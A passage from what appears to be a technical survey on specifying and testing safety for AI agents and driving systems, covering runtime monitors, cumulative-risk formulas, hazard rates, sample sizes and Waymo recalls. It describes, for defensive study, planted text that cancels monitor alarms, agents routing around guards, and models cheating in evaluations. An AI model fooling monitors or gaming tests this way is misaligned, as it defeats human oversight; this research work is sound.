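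Wang and Wei learned each chain from only 30 runs. By their own calculation, estimating the chance of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and at least 530 for household tasks. In small samples, the added 1 has a noticeable effect. If the agent has moved on from a state ten times and four states can follow it, a move it has never made gets a probability of 1 in 14. The chain also assumes that only the current state matters. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after being interrupted, and no condition records this, the estimate will be too optimistic after interruptions.

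ProbGuard is therefore more useful for early warning than for enforcing rules. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent may continue even with an estimated 10% chance of a violation. If the violation is irreversible, a hard rule should still block the last step that leads to it.

### What the record has to contain

All three systems depend on a record of past events, so an expressive language is of little use if the record is poor. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from public security benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with data and time limits. They began with five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

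On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders try to mislead an agent through the material it reads, the rules flagged 70% of the 1,931 successful attacks against GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29%. In 52% of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually only one call earlier.

The logic contributed nothing to these results because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The condition "without an earlier approval" was always true, so the rules flagged every risky action, as a list of keywords would have. Better record-keeping alone could not fix this, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer replies to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an explicit approval before the agent changed any data. None of the three security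 benchmarks in the study recorded when events happened, so the researchers had to invent logs to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

The logic helped when the record did contain relevant history. One rule for banking tasks flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the customer's account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%.

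The history can be false. If an outsider's text enters the record in the same format as account data, the monitor may treat an unknown recipient as a known one. In a test of this weakness, planted text cancelled 94% of the alarms about transfers. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. This eliminated the false entries they had tried and left the other results unchanged. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on records without planted text, so a test without an adversary would not have shown which one was sound.

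They recommend recording twelve items for every event:

- the time, the actor, the tool, the action, and the object and recipient of the action
- the source of the data and how far to trust it
- the approval and the session to which the event belongs
- the state of the system before and after

Someone who writes a rule can use this list to check whether a monitor will be able to evaluate it.

How much a rule-writer knows about the task also matters. Both groups used R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent conversations, 301 of them unsafe. The five general rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks. These caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct. Kekatos and colleagues argue that most of the harm in R-Judge lies in the meaning of the text, which rules about the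 structure of a run can't capture. The contracts did much better than this argument would suggest, perhaps because they also match patterns in the text. But nobody has shown that they would do as well on risks not on the list.

### How an agent's steps differ from frames

A later frame can make up for a missed one if the car still has room to brake. An agent's mistakes range from harmless to permanent, often within one task. A failed search wastes a second, but nobody can unsend an email. A single limit on the number of wrong steps would treat the two alike. Whoever writes the requirement has to sort the agent's tools by whether their effects can be undone, and sort them again whenever a tool changes, as Railway's did.

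In driving, a detector's output has only a limited influence on what the camera sees next, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. If a monitor blocks one route to a goal, the agent may take another. In one τ-bench study cited by Dantas and colleagues, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study. Agent-C and ContrAgent achieved far better results, which suggests that the outcome depends on whether the rules also cover the alternative routes. The share of unsafe actions that a guard blocks is a poor measure of safety for a whole task.

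Averaging works for the taxiing aircraft because all 12 images bear on whether there is a sign, and 6 detections are enough to confirm one despite 6 misses. An agent's steps, however, build on one another. If it picks the wrong customer in step 2, it may carry out steps 3 to 20 flawlessly on the wrong account. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise warn that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. Agents sometimes correct their mistakes, for example when a program they have written fails its tests. But somebody or something has to detect the error first, whereas the 6-of-12 rule works without anyone knowing which images were wrong.

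Attackers can fool a LiDAR, but they don't cause most of its misses on the road. An agent that reads email or web pages, however, routinely handles text from strangers, some of whom may want to steer it. Kekatos and colleagues describe a benchmark of attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time, using chains of calls that look harmless one by one. The average rate of violations in ordinary use is of little help against such attacks, because an attacker looks for a sequence that the rules allow. An attacker can also learn from a violation budget how many violations are available, and if the agent may send one unapproved message in a thousand, the attacker needs only that one.

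### Where a number still suits an agent

A budget suits an agent when each unit of harm is small, somebody can bear the total and the order of the harms doesn't matter. A shop might let its agent grant up to $500 a day in goodwill credits without approval. Some credits will go to customers who don't deserve them, perhaps including a few who have learned what to say to get one. The shop can lose at most $500 a day on these credits, even if an attacker causes every error. The same reasoning applies to tokens, computing time and retries of failed calls.

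An m-in-K rule can also use hours instead of frames. One rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested on invented logs allows a device to be operated at most twice in any six hours. Such a limit makes sense for equipment that wears out or overheats.

A few breaches of some procedural rules can also be tolerable. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. They counted a task as reliably done only if the model reached the right result and broke no rules in all four attempts. Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three customer-service fields, mainly because of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. It broke that rule in at least 97% of its otherwise successful runs. Without the rule, its scores ranged from 19% to 59%.

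A company could reasonably allow a share of such turns, but each rule needs its own limit. If these turns were counted together with refunds made without approval, a thousand harmless breaches would hide one expensive one. The limit should be zero for disclosing private data, paying a stranger or deleting the only copy of something.

A monitor needs its own limit on false alarms, because they interrupt legitimate work and wear out reviewers. At the five general rules' 29% false-alarm rate, 1,000 ordinary tasks a day would produce about 290 false alarms. If a reviewer can examine 20 a day, the limit is 2%. The developers then have to improve the rules or the record until the monitor meets that limit, because raising the alarm threshold for irreversible actions would replace false alarms with missed violations, which do more harm.

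## What per-step test scores say about cumulative risk

An agent may still commit irreversible violations even when the limit for them is zero. Test reports usually give the violation rate for a single step or short run, but whoever approves the agent needs to know the cumulative risk, which is the probability of at least one serious failure over a whole task, a period of use or a fleet.

If an agent breaks a rule with probability p at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

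1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all n steps without one. At a violation rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.37, so the risk is 63%. An agent that follows the rule in 99.9% of its steps would break it in nearly two tasks out of three.

| Violation rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
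| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To find the per-step rate that a task limit q requires, solve the formula for p:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

If the chance of any violation over 1,000 steps is limited to 1%, the per-step probability p is about 0.001%, or one violation in 100,000 steps. Dividing the limit by the number of steps gives almost the same answer. As with limits on expected cost, this shortcut doesn't require violations at different steps to be independent.

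The formula works for task failures as well as for violations, but the two have different rates, and a success rate alone is not enough to calculate a violation rate. In the shop tests of Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no guard broke a rule in 7% of tasks and failed 16.5% without breaking one.

### One average, many different risks

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If hᵢ is the hazard rate at step i, the cumulative risk is

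1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

This version is always correct. The simpler formula replaces every hᵢ with the average rate p, so it is wrong if some tasks are riskier than others or the risk changes during a task.

Suppose four agents have the same per-step score: each breaks a rule in 1% of all steps, and each task has 100 steps. The first agent has a 1% rate in every task, and 63% of its tasks contain a violation. The second has a 2% rate in half of its tasks and zero in the other half, and only 43% of its tasks contain a violation, because the same number of violations falls on fewer tasks. The third breaks a rule at every step of one task in 100 and never in the others, so its cumulative risk is 1%. The fourth commits exactly one violation in every task, so its cumulative risk is 100%.

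Clustering therefore lowers the risk of at least one violation but raises the risk of exceeding an error budget, as it does for missed frames in a video. If the agent may make up to three minor slips in a task, it exceeds this budget in 1.8% of tasks when the slip rate is 1% per step in every task, and in 7.1% when all the slips fall in half of the tasks. The average is also of little use to a customer whose tasks all come from the risky half, where 87% of tasks contain at least one slip.

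### Steps that an agent can take back

A formula that assumes any incorrect step makes the task fail is too pessimistic if the agent can correct its mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. In successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect, depending on the type of task. Successful runs on customer-service tasks averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8.0% were incorrect, or about one per run. If any incorrect step made the task fail, an agent with that error rate would complete only about a third of tasks of this length.

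Step scores can also rank agents in the wrong order. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest task success of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks. Under the labelling rules, any step that builds on an uncorrected mistake also counts as incorrect, so an agent that continues without correcting its first mistake may get many more incorrect steps than one that stops.

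An agent can correct a mistake and complete its task without undoing a violation. For example, an agent that has emailed private data to a stranger may still complete the task perfectly, but the data has leaked. The label "incorrect" covers misread search results as well as policy violations, so the 8.0% is not a violation rate. To estimate the risk of a violation, testers have to count violations separately and check which ones someone could reverse in time.

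### Steps that depend on earlier ones

Per-step scores underestimate cumulative risk if a mistake leads the agent into situations the test didn't include. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an agent a picture taken in a simulated home and ask it to find the exact spot and angle it was taken from. At each step the agent moves 25 centimetres, turns 45 degrees, tilts its camera or declares that it has finished.

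Researchers trained one version of the agent, based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, by rewarding it for choosing the same next action as an expert program. In situations from the expert's own routes, it chose the expert's action 72.1% of the time. But it completed only 9.4% of whole tasks, down from 24.8% before this training. The researchers explain that errors accumulate over roughly 30 decisions per task and that the agent never learned to recover from them, since its training contained only situations the expert had reached.

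With 30 independent steps, however, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.721³⁰, or about 1 in 18,000, which is far below 9.4%. That count includes the steps a lost agent takes until it runs out of time. The shortest route takes 2 to 8 actions in a single room and 10 to 20 in a home with several rooms. The formula predicts 14% success (0.721⁶) for a route of five actions plus the final declaration, and 0.5% (0.721¹⁶) for fifteen actions plus the declaration. The agent succeeded in 17% of single-room tasks and 2% of multi-room tasks. This rough agreement suggests that the agent's first mistake usually decided the outcome. It also shows that n should be the number of steps a task needs, not the number a failing agent takes.

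A wrong turn in a simulated living room harms nobody, so none of these failures is a safety violation. But an agent that handles payments could also reach a state its testers never examined, and its violation rate there might be very different from the rate they measured.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how mistakes affect later steps in a much simpler task. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the tasks. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not happen until turn 69.

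Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations, that the conversation was getting longer and that the models were being influenced by their own mistakes. To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a text full of errors.

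Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For the other models, deleting older turns from the conversation helped, but asking them to check their previous answers did not solve the problem.

Agents now commonly reason before they act, so self-conditioning may matter less than it did in 2025, but it may still occur in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% of the failures on the research benchmark GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household benchmark resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs are correct takes judgement. Testers can check a particular agent by starting some tests from a history that already contains mistakes. For a safety requirement,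 those mistakes should include rule violations, since the experiments with running totals don't show whether an agent that has broken one rule is more likely to break another.

When step accuracy is very high, small differences can have a large effect on how long a task a model can complete. In a version of the task with all the words in one message, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, about five times as many as Claude Sonnet 4, which could add up 432. If errors were independent, these results would imply step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%. A benchmark of single steps would need tens of thousands of examples to distinguish the two models reliably.

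### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Anyone who tests an agent on one-hour tasks and wants to use it for ten hours has to assume something about how the hazard rate changes. The debate about this assumption uses data on task failure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

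Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant for every minute of human working time. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate s follows from

T(s) = T(50%) × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

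Under the constant-hazard formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

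S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, λ sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

The value of κ makes a large difference to any extrapolation. Suppose an agent fails 1% of one-hour tasks. If the same curve applies to longer ones, it would fail the following share of ten-hour tasks:

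| Hazard rate | κ | Ten-hour tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.6 | 3.9% |
| Constant | 1 | 9.6% |
| Rising | 1.6 | 33% |

Extrapolating to high reliability is even less certain. Under the Weibull curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes if κ is 1 and 31 seconds if κ is 0.6. METR uses a different curve, the log-logistic, which fits the data slightly better. According to Ord, its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, and the data aren't enough to determine which is right. Safety often requires far more than 99% reliability, where the two curves differ even more.

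### Why success curves cannot settle the question

The hazard rate across all tasks can fall even when it stays constant within each task. In the earlier example, an agent breaks a rule in 2% of steps in half of its tasks and never in the other half. The hazard rate across all tasks is 1% at the first step but 0.24% by step 100, because most of the tasks still free of violations come from the half where the agent never breaks the rule. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

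Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how far the problem goes. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard rate throughout the task. The chance of completing a particular task of length t is then

exp(−Z × (t/λ)^κ)

where κ now describes what happens within a task. Zhao proves that if a Weibull curve fitted across many tasks has a shape of 0.6, the κ within each task can be 0.6 or any higher number. The same success curve is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Collecting more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

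When the same task is run several times, the usual measure is passᵏ, the probability that k runs all succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.) If an agent succeeds in y of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is C(y, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

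Two agents that each succeed in 50% of runs can have different pass⁸ scores. If one always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass⁸ is 50%. If the other has a 50% chance of solving each task, its pass⁸ is 0.4%. Testers can use the same calculation for safety by counting runs without a violation instead of successful runs. Xiao and colleagues combined success and safety in their four-attempt measure of reliability.

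Zhao uses pass² to estimate κ. For a single task, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the chance for one run:

exp(−2Z × (t/λ)^κ) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/κ) × t/λ)^κ)

Two runs of a task of length t are thus as likely to both succeed as one run of a task 2^(1/κ) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and we measure the task length at which two runs have a 50% chance of both succeeding. If that length is 30 minutes, κ is 1. If it is 19 minutes, κ is 0.6, and if it is 42 minutes, κ is 2.

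Zhao cites a calculation, based on METR's data, that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon for one run. If the hazard rate were constant, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio implies a κ of about 1.6, which would mean that the hazard rate rises as a task goes on.

Zhao's own estimates are less clear. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard rate for any model with 95% confidence. Comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it did so for three of the five models that Zhao could compare this way. On tasks for which METR had timed a human, however, none of ten models in the newer data showed a rising rate.

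All these estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent and that longer tasks are not systematically harder per minute than shorter ones. Runs that share a faulty server tend to fail together, which would make the hazard rate appear to rise.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's interpretation also requires the first steps of a long task to be exactly as hard as they would be in a short task. Results recorded only at the end of each task can rarely test this, because one can draw a single survival curve through any success rates that fall with task length, whatever happened during the early steps.

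Giving a model the same steps in tasks of two lengths tests the assumption directly. Zhao asked models to calculate a chain of numbers, where each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another. The 24-step version of each problem consists of the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one.

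The effect recurred in three experiments with new problems. One used another model, gpt-oss-20b, which was 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task continued to step 96. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate for steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

Longer lists in the prompt caused much of this. With the question otherwise unchanged, they lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. Zhao couldn't determine whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or made mistakes because their reasoning also became longer.

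The hazard rate also rose within runs. If it were the same in both halves of a 48-step run, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would be about the square of the share with the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate dropped back to the level of a short task.

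These experiments tested two small open models on arithmetic, not agents with tools, and measured mistakes rather than violations. But they show that a per-step score from short tasks can greatly overstate performance on long ones, even if the steps are identical and the model reasons before it answers. Splitting a long job into short ones may help, but only if someone or something verifies each intermediate result, because otherwise a wrong result at step 24 carries into every later step.

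### From one run to a million

Cumulative risk also grows with the number of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a developer may test a model with a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may have a small chance of producing a harmful one next time. If pᵢ is that chance for query i, the risk over n queries is

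1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when the risk from each query is low. Over 10,000 independent queries that each have a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, it is 63%.

If every query is drawn independently from the same population, the simple formula still works with the average p, even when some queries are riskier than others. But the average is hard to measure, because a few rare queries may account for most of it. Suppose one query in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. A test with 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, so the system would probably get a perfect score. Over 90,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99%.

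Jones and colleagues therefore estimate a probability for each test query instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. Their forecast works as follows:

1. For each query, they sample many answers, or calculate directly how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are among the test queries.
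4. They extend the line to estimate the scores of much rarer queries, convert these back into probabilities and calculate the risk for the larger number of queries.

The main tests of the method used requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Forecasts of the risk of at least one harmful answer were less accurate. Based on 1,000 queries, they were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

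An error of that size may be acceptable for judging whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a hundred, but not for checking a required limit of 1%. The method also assumes that the queries after release resemble those in the test, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. And it could not predict the isolated dangerous queries in the example above from a test that contained none, because the other queries give no sign of them.

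For agents, a per-run rate is often more useful than a per-step rate because it already includes whatever happens between the steps. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, a violation becomes more likely than not after 69 runs. A team that starts 100 runs a day should therefore expect a violation on more days than not, if its work resembles the test. But an average of 1% over 25 test scenarios could also come from an agent that breaks the rule in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would face a much higher risk than the average suggests, and everyone else would face none. Per-scenario rates would show whether the violations are concentrated in this way.

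Cheating in tests is another reason not to infer safety from task success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have completed a difficult task. If a benchmark counts such a run as a success, more violations raise the score.

### When agents copy each other

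Agents that work together may not be independent if they can see each other's actions, because one might copy a violation it has seen another commit. The self-conditioning experiments tested single models, so they don't show how often this would happen, but a made-up example shows how it would change the risk.

Copying makes further violations more likely after the first one. It does not by itself make the first more likely, because until then there is nothing to copy. Suppose ten agents work together and each has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on its own. If they act independently, the chance that at least one breaks it is 9.6%, and the chance that two or more do is 0.4%. If the others see the first violation while they are still working and each has a 50% chance of copying it, the chance of at least one violation stays at 9.6%, but the chance that two or more agents break the rule rises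 to about 9.5%.

If agents copied each other's violations, they would undermine safeguards that rely on a majority of agents following the rules, such as having three agents check a fourth. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this copying. Testers could instead have one agent in a team break a rule and count how many of the others do the same.

### What a benchmark should report

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and found that researchers increasingly score individual steps, because a single pass or fail reveals less and less as tasks get longer. They warn that the step scores used in training and those used in evaluation may share the same mistaken idea of progress. Step scores are useful for finding out where a run went wrong, but a benchmark that supports a safety requirement also has to provide the following:

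| What to report | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Task success and each kind of violation, separately for every run | Seeing whether an agent succeeds by breaking rules, or avoids violations by doing nothing |
| The number of steps and the step of the first violation | Calculating hazard rates without assuming that they are constant |
| Several runs of each task, with results for each task | Telling a few dangerous tasks from a small risk in all of them |
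| Results at fixed checkpoints in tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps | Checking whether scores from short tasks apply to longer ones |
| Results from starting points that include earlier mistakes | Estimating what happens after the first error |
| Results for agents working alone and in teams | Detecting violations that spread |

Few benchmarks would need to be rebuilt. As Zhao points out, those that already repeat runs need only create tasks with comparable openings and record whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance. To measure safety, they would instead record whether each run is still free of violations. The checkpoint must be the same for all agents, or a developer could choose the one that makes its own agent look best.

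The way violations are spread across tasks can change the decision about an agent even when the average rate stays the same. Suppose a benchmark runs 50 tasks eight times each and finds four violations in 400 runs, a rate of 1%. If all four occurred in the same task, 98% of tasks had no violations, and the developers could withhold the permission that task requires. If they occurred in four different tasks, only 92% of tasks had no violations, and removing one permission might not help much.

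## Testing the requirement and watching it in use

Tests of whether a system meets a sequence requirement should count encounters or, for an agent, tasks, rather than frames or steps. A three-second encounter with one pedestrian contains 86 sliding windows of five frames, but neighbouring windows share four frames, and all 86 show the same person in the same light.

Suppose a test consists of 200 encounters of 90 frames each. The detector breaks the 1-in-5 rule in 172 of the 17,200 windows, or 1.0%, with 43 of these windows in each of four encounters. A formula that treats the windows as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85% to 1.15%. To allow for the dependence, a tester can resample whole encounters, as for the Markov chain, calculate the share of windows that break the rule in each draw, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

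Most draws of 200 encounters contain between one and eight bad ones, counting repeats, so the second interval runs from 0.25% to 2.0%. If the requirement allowed 1.5% of windows to break, the detector would seem to pass based on the first interval, but we couldn't tell from the second whether it passes.

Resampling works badly when bad encounters are rare. In this example it puts the upper limit at 4% of encounters, but an exact binomial calculation gives 5%. If the test contained no bad encounters, every resample would also contain none, and the interval would shrink to zero.

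Encounters can also depend on one another, as SMIRK's many encounters with the same construction worker do. A tester should then resample people, places or days instead of individual encounters. Similarly, if an agent attempts each task eight times, the tester should resample those eight runs as a group.

### How many encounters are enough

If a system fails in a share q of independent encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. A clean test supports the limit q with 95% confidence once this chance is no more than 5%:

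n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The same shortcut works for failures per hour.

| Requirement | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of an agent's tasks contain a violation | 299 tasks |
| The system fails to confirm at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of "No Entry" signs | about 15,000 approaches |
| The network detects 99.99% of stop signs in time | about 30,000 signs |
| At most 10⁻³ failures per hour | about 3,000 hours |
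| At most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | about 300 million hours |

A system that only just meets its limit will usually fail such a test. Even if the sign detector's true failure rate were half the limit, it would get through 15,000 approaches without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. Testers can allow a few failures if they make the test longer. Allowing up to three failures in 38,800 approaches gives the same confidence, and the system at half the limit passes 46% of the time. Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before they start.

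### What 26,393 images can show

Pai calculates a sample size for the sign detector in a different way, from Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average. If η is the number of samples, ε the largest acceptable difference and δ the chance of exceeding it, then

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the difference between the 10% miss rate allowed in testing and the 12.4% allowed in service. These values require 26,393 test images. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very unlikely to be above 11.2%.

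Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious number because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai points out that other methods need fewer samples. The normal approximation, for example, gives about 6,800 at a miss rate of 10%. But halving ε would quadruple the number with either method.

Neither number shows that the system confirms enough signs, because both concern the average miss rate per image. The network that never detects the faded 1% of signs would pass, although it would fail in about 150 of 15,000 complete approaches.

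The 26,393 images must also be independent. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would be enough images but would contain far less information. The safest way to get independent images is to take one from each of 26,393 separate approaches. A tester who did this could record the whole approach each time and test the real requirement. If the system confirmed every sign, the result would support the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99.5% confidence.

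### Evidence for very rare failures

A limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour is too low to test directly. The test would take three hundred million hours of driving, or about 34,000 years. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and a new version of the software could invalidate all the data collected before it.

Decomposition replaces one very small probability with several larger ones. Salay and colleagues, for example, use the product of three rates. Suppose a dangerous scenario arises once in 100 hours, the detector makes a dangerous sequence of misses in one of every 1,000 such scenarios, and a backup brake fails to prevent a crash in one of every 1,000 such sequences. The product is 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. Supporting each of the last two rates with 95% confidence takes only 3,000 trials without a failure, or 4,100 if all three estimates should hold together with that confidence.

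The backup brake is an example of redundancy. Pai notes that a system with a single channel, like the sign detector, needs stricter limits for its parts than a redundant one. But to measure how often the backup fails when the detector has already failed, testers need 3,000 dangerous sequences. Waiting for those on the road would take 300 million hours, the same number the decomposition was meant to avoid, so testers have to produce the sequences deliberately. Recreating the causes, such as fog or low sun, is better than just deleting detections from the data, because fog might disable the backup as well.

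Simulation makes such trials practical, and testers can concentrate on difficult conditions as long as they then weight the results by how often those conditions occur in real use. Suppose half of the simulated drives take place in heavy rain, with a failure rate of 1%, and the rest have a failure rate of 0.01%. The unweighted average is 0.5%, but if it rains heavily during only 2% of real driving, the correct figure is 0.03%. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that the simulator lacks, so testers should also replay recorded encounters in the simulator and check whether the system fails in the same ones as it did on the road.

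Developers can also release a system in stages, for example with a safety driver first and without one later. Success at one stage provides only limited reassurance about the next. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and at that rate three failures would be expected in the next 10,000 hours. A staged release is therefore appropriate only if people can survive the failures that might occur at each stage. The evidence also covers only the conditions of the earlier stages.

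### A good record and a repeated failure

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles in five areas without anyone behind the wheel. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. These figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. With that many crashes, chance alone would change the 82% reduction by only two or three percentage points. Waymo's 95% reduction for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

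Independent evidence also supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But even this large fleet has not driven enough to demonstrate a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles take 13.6 million hours, less than a twentieth of the 300 million hours needed.

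Waymo's cars nevertheless kept failing to avoid freeway closures and construction zones. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) reports that cars drove past signs for closed freeway ramps once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, where these events occurred. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction on 18 May, and that Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June.

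The freeway service resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

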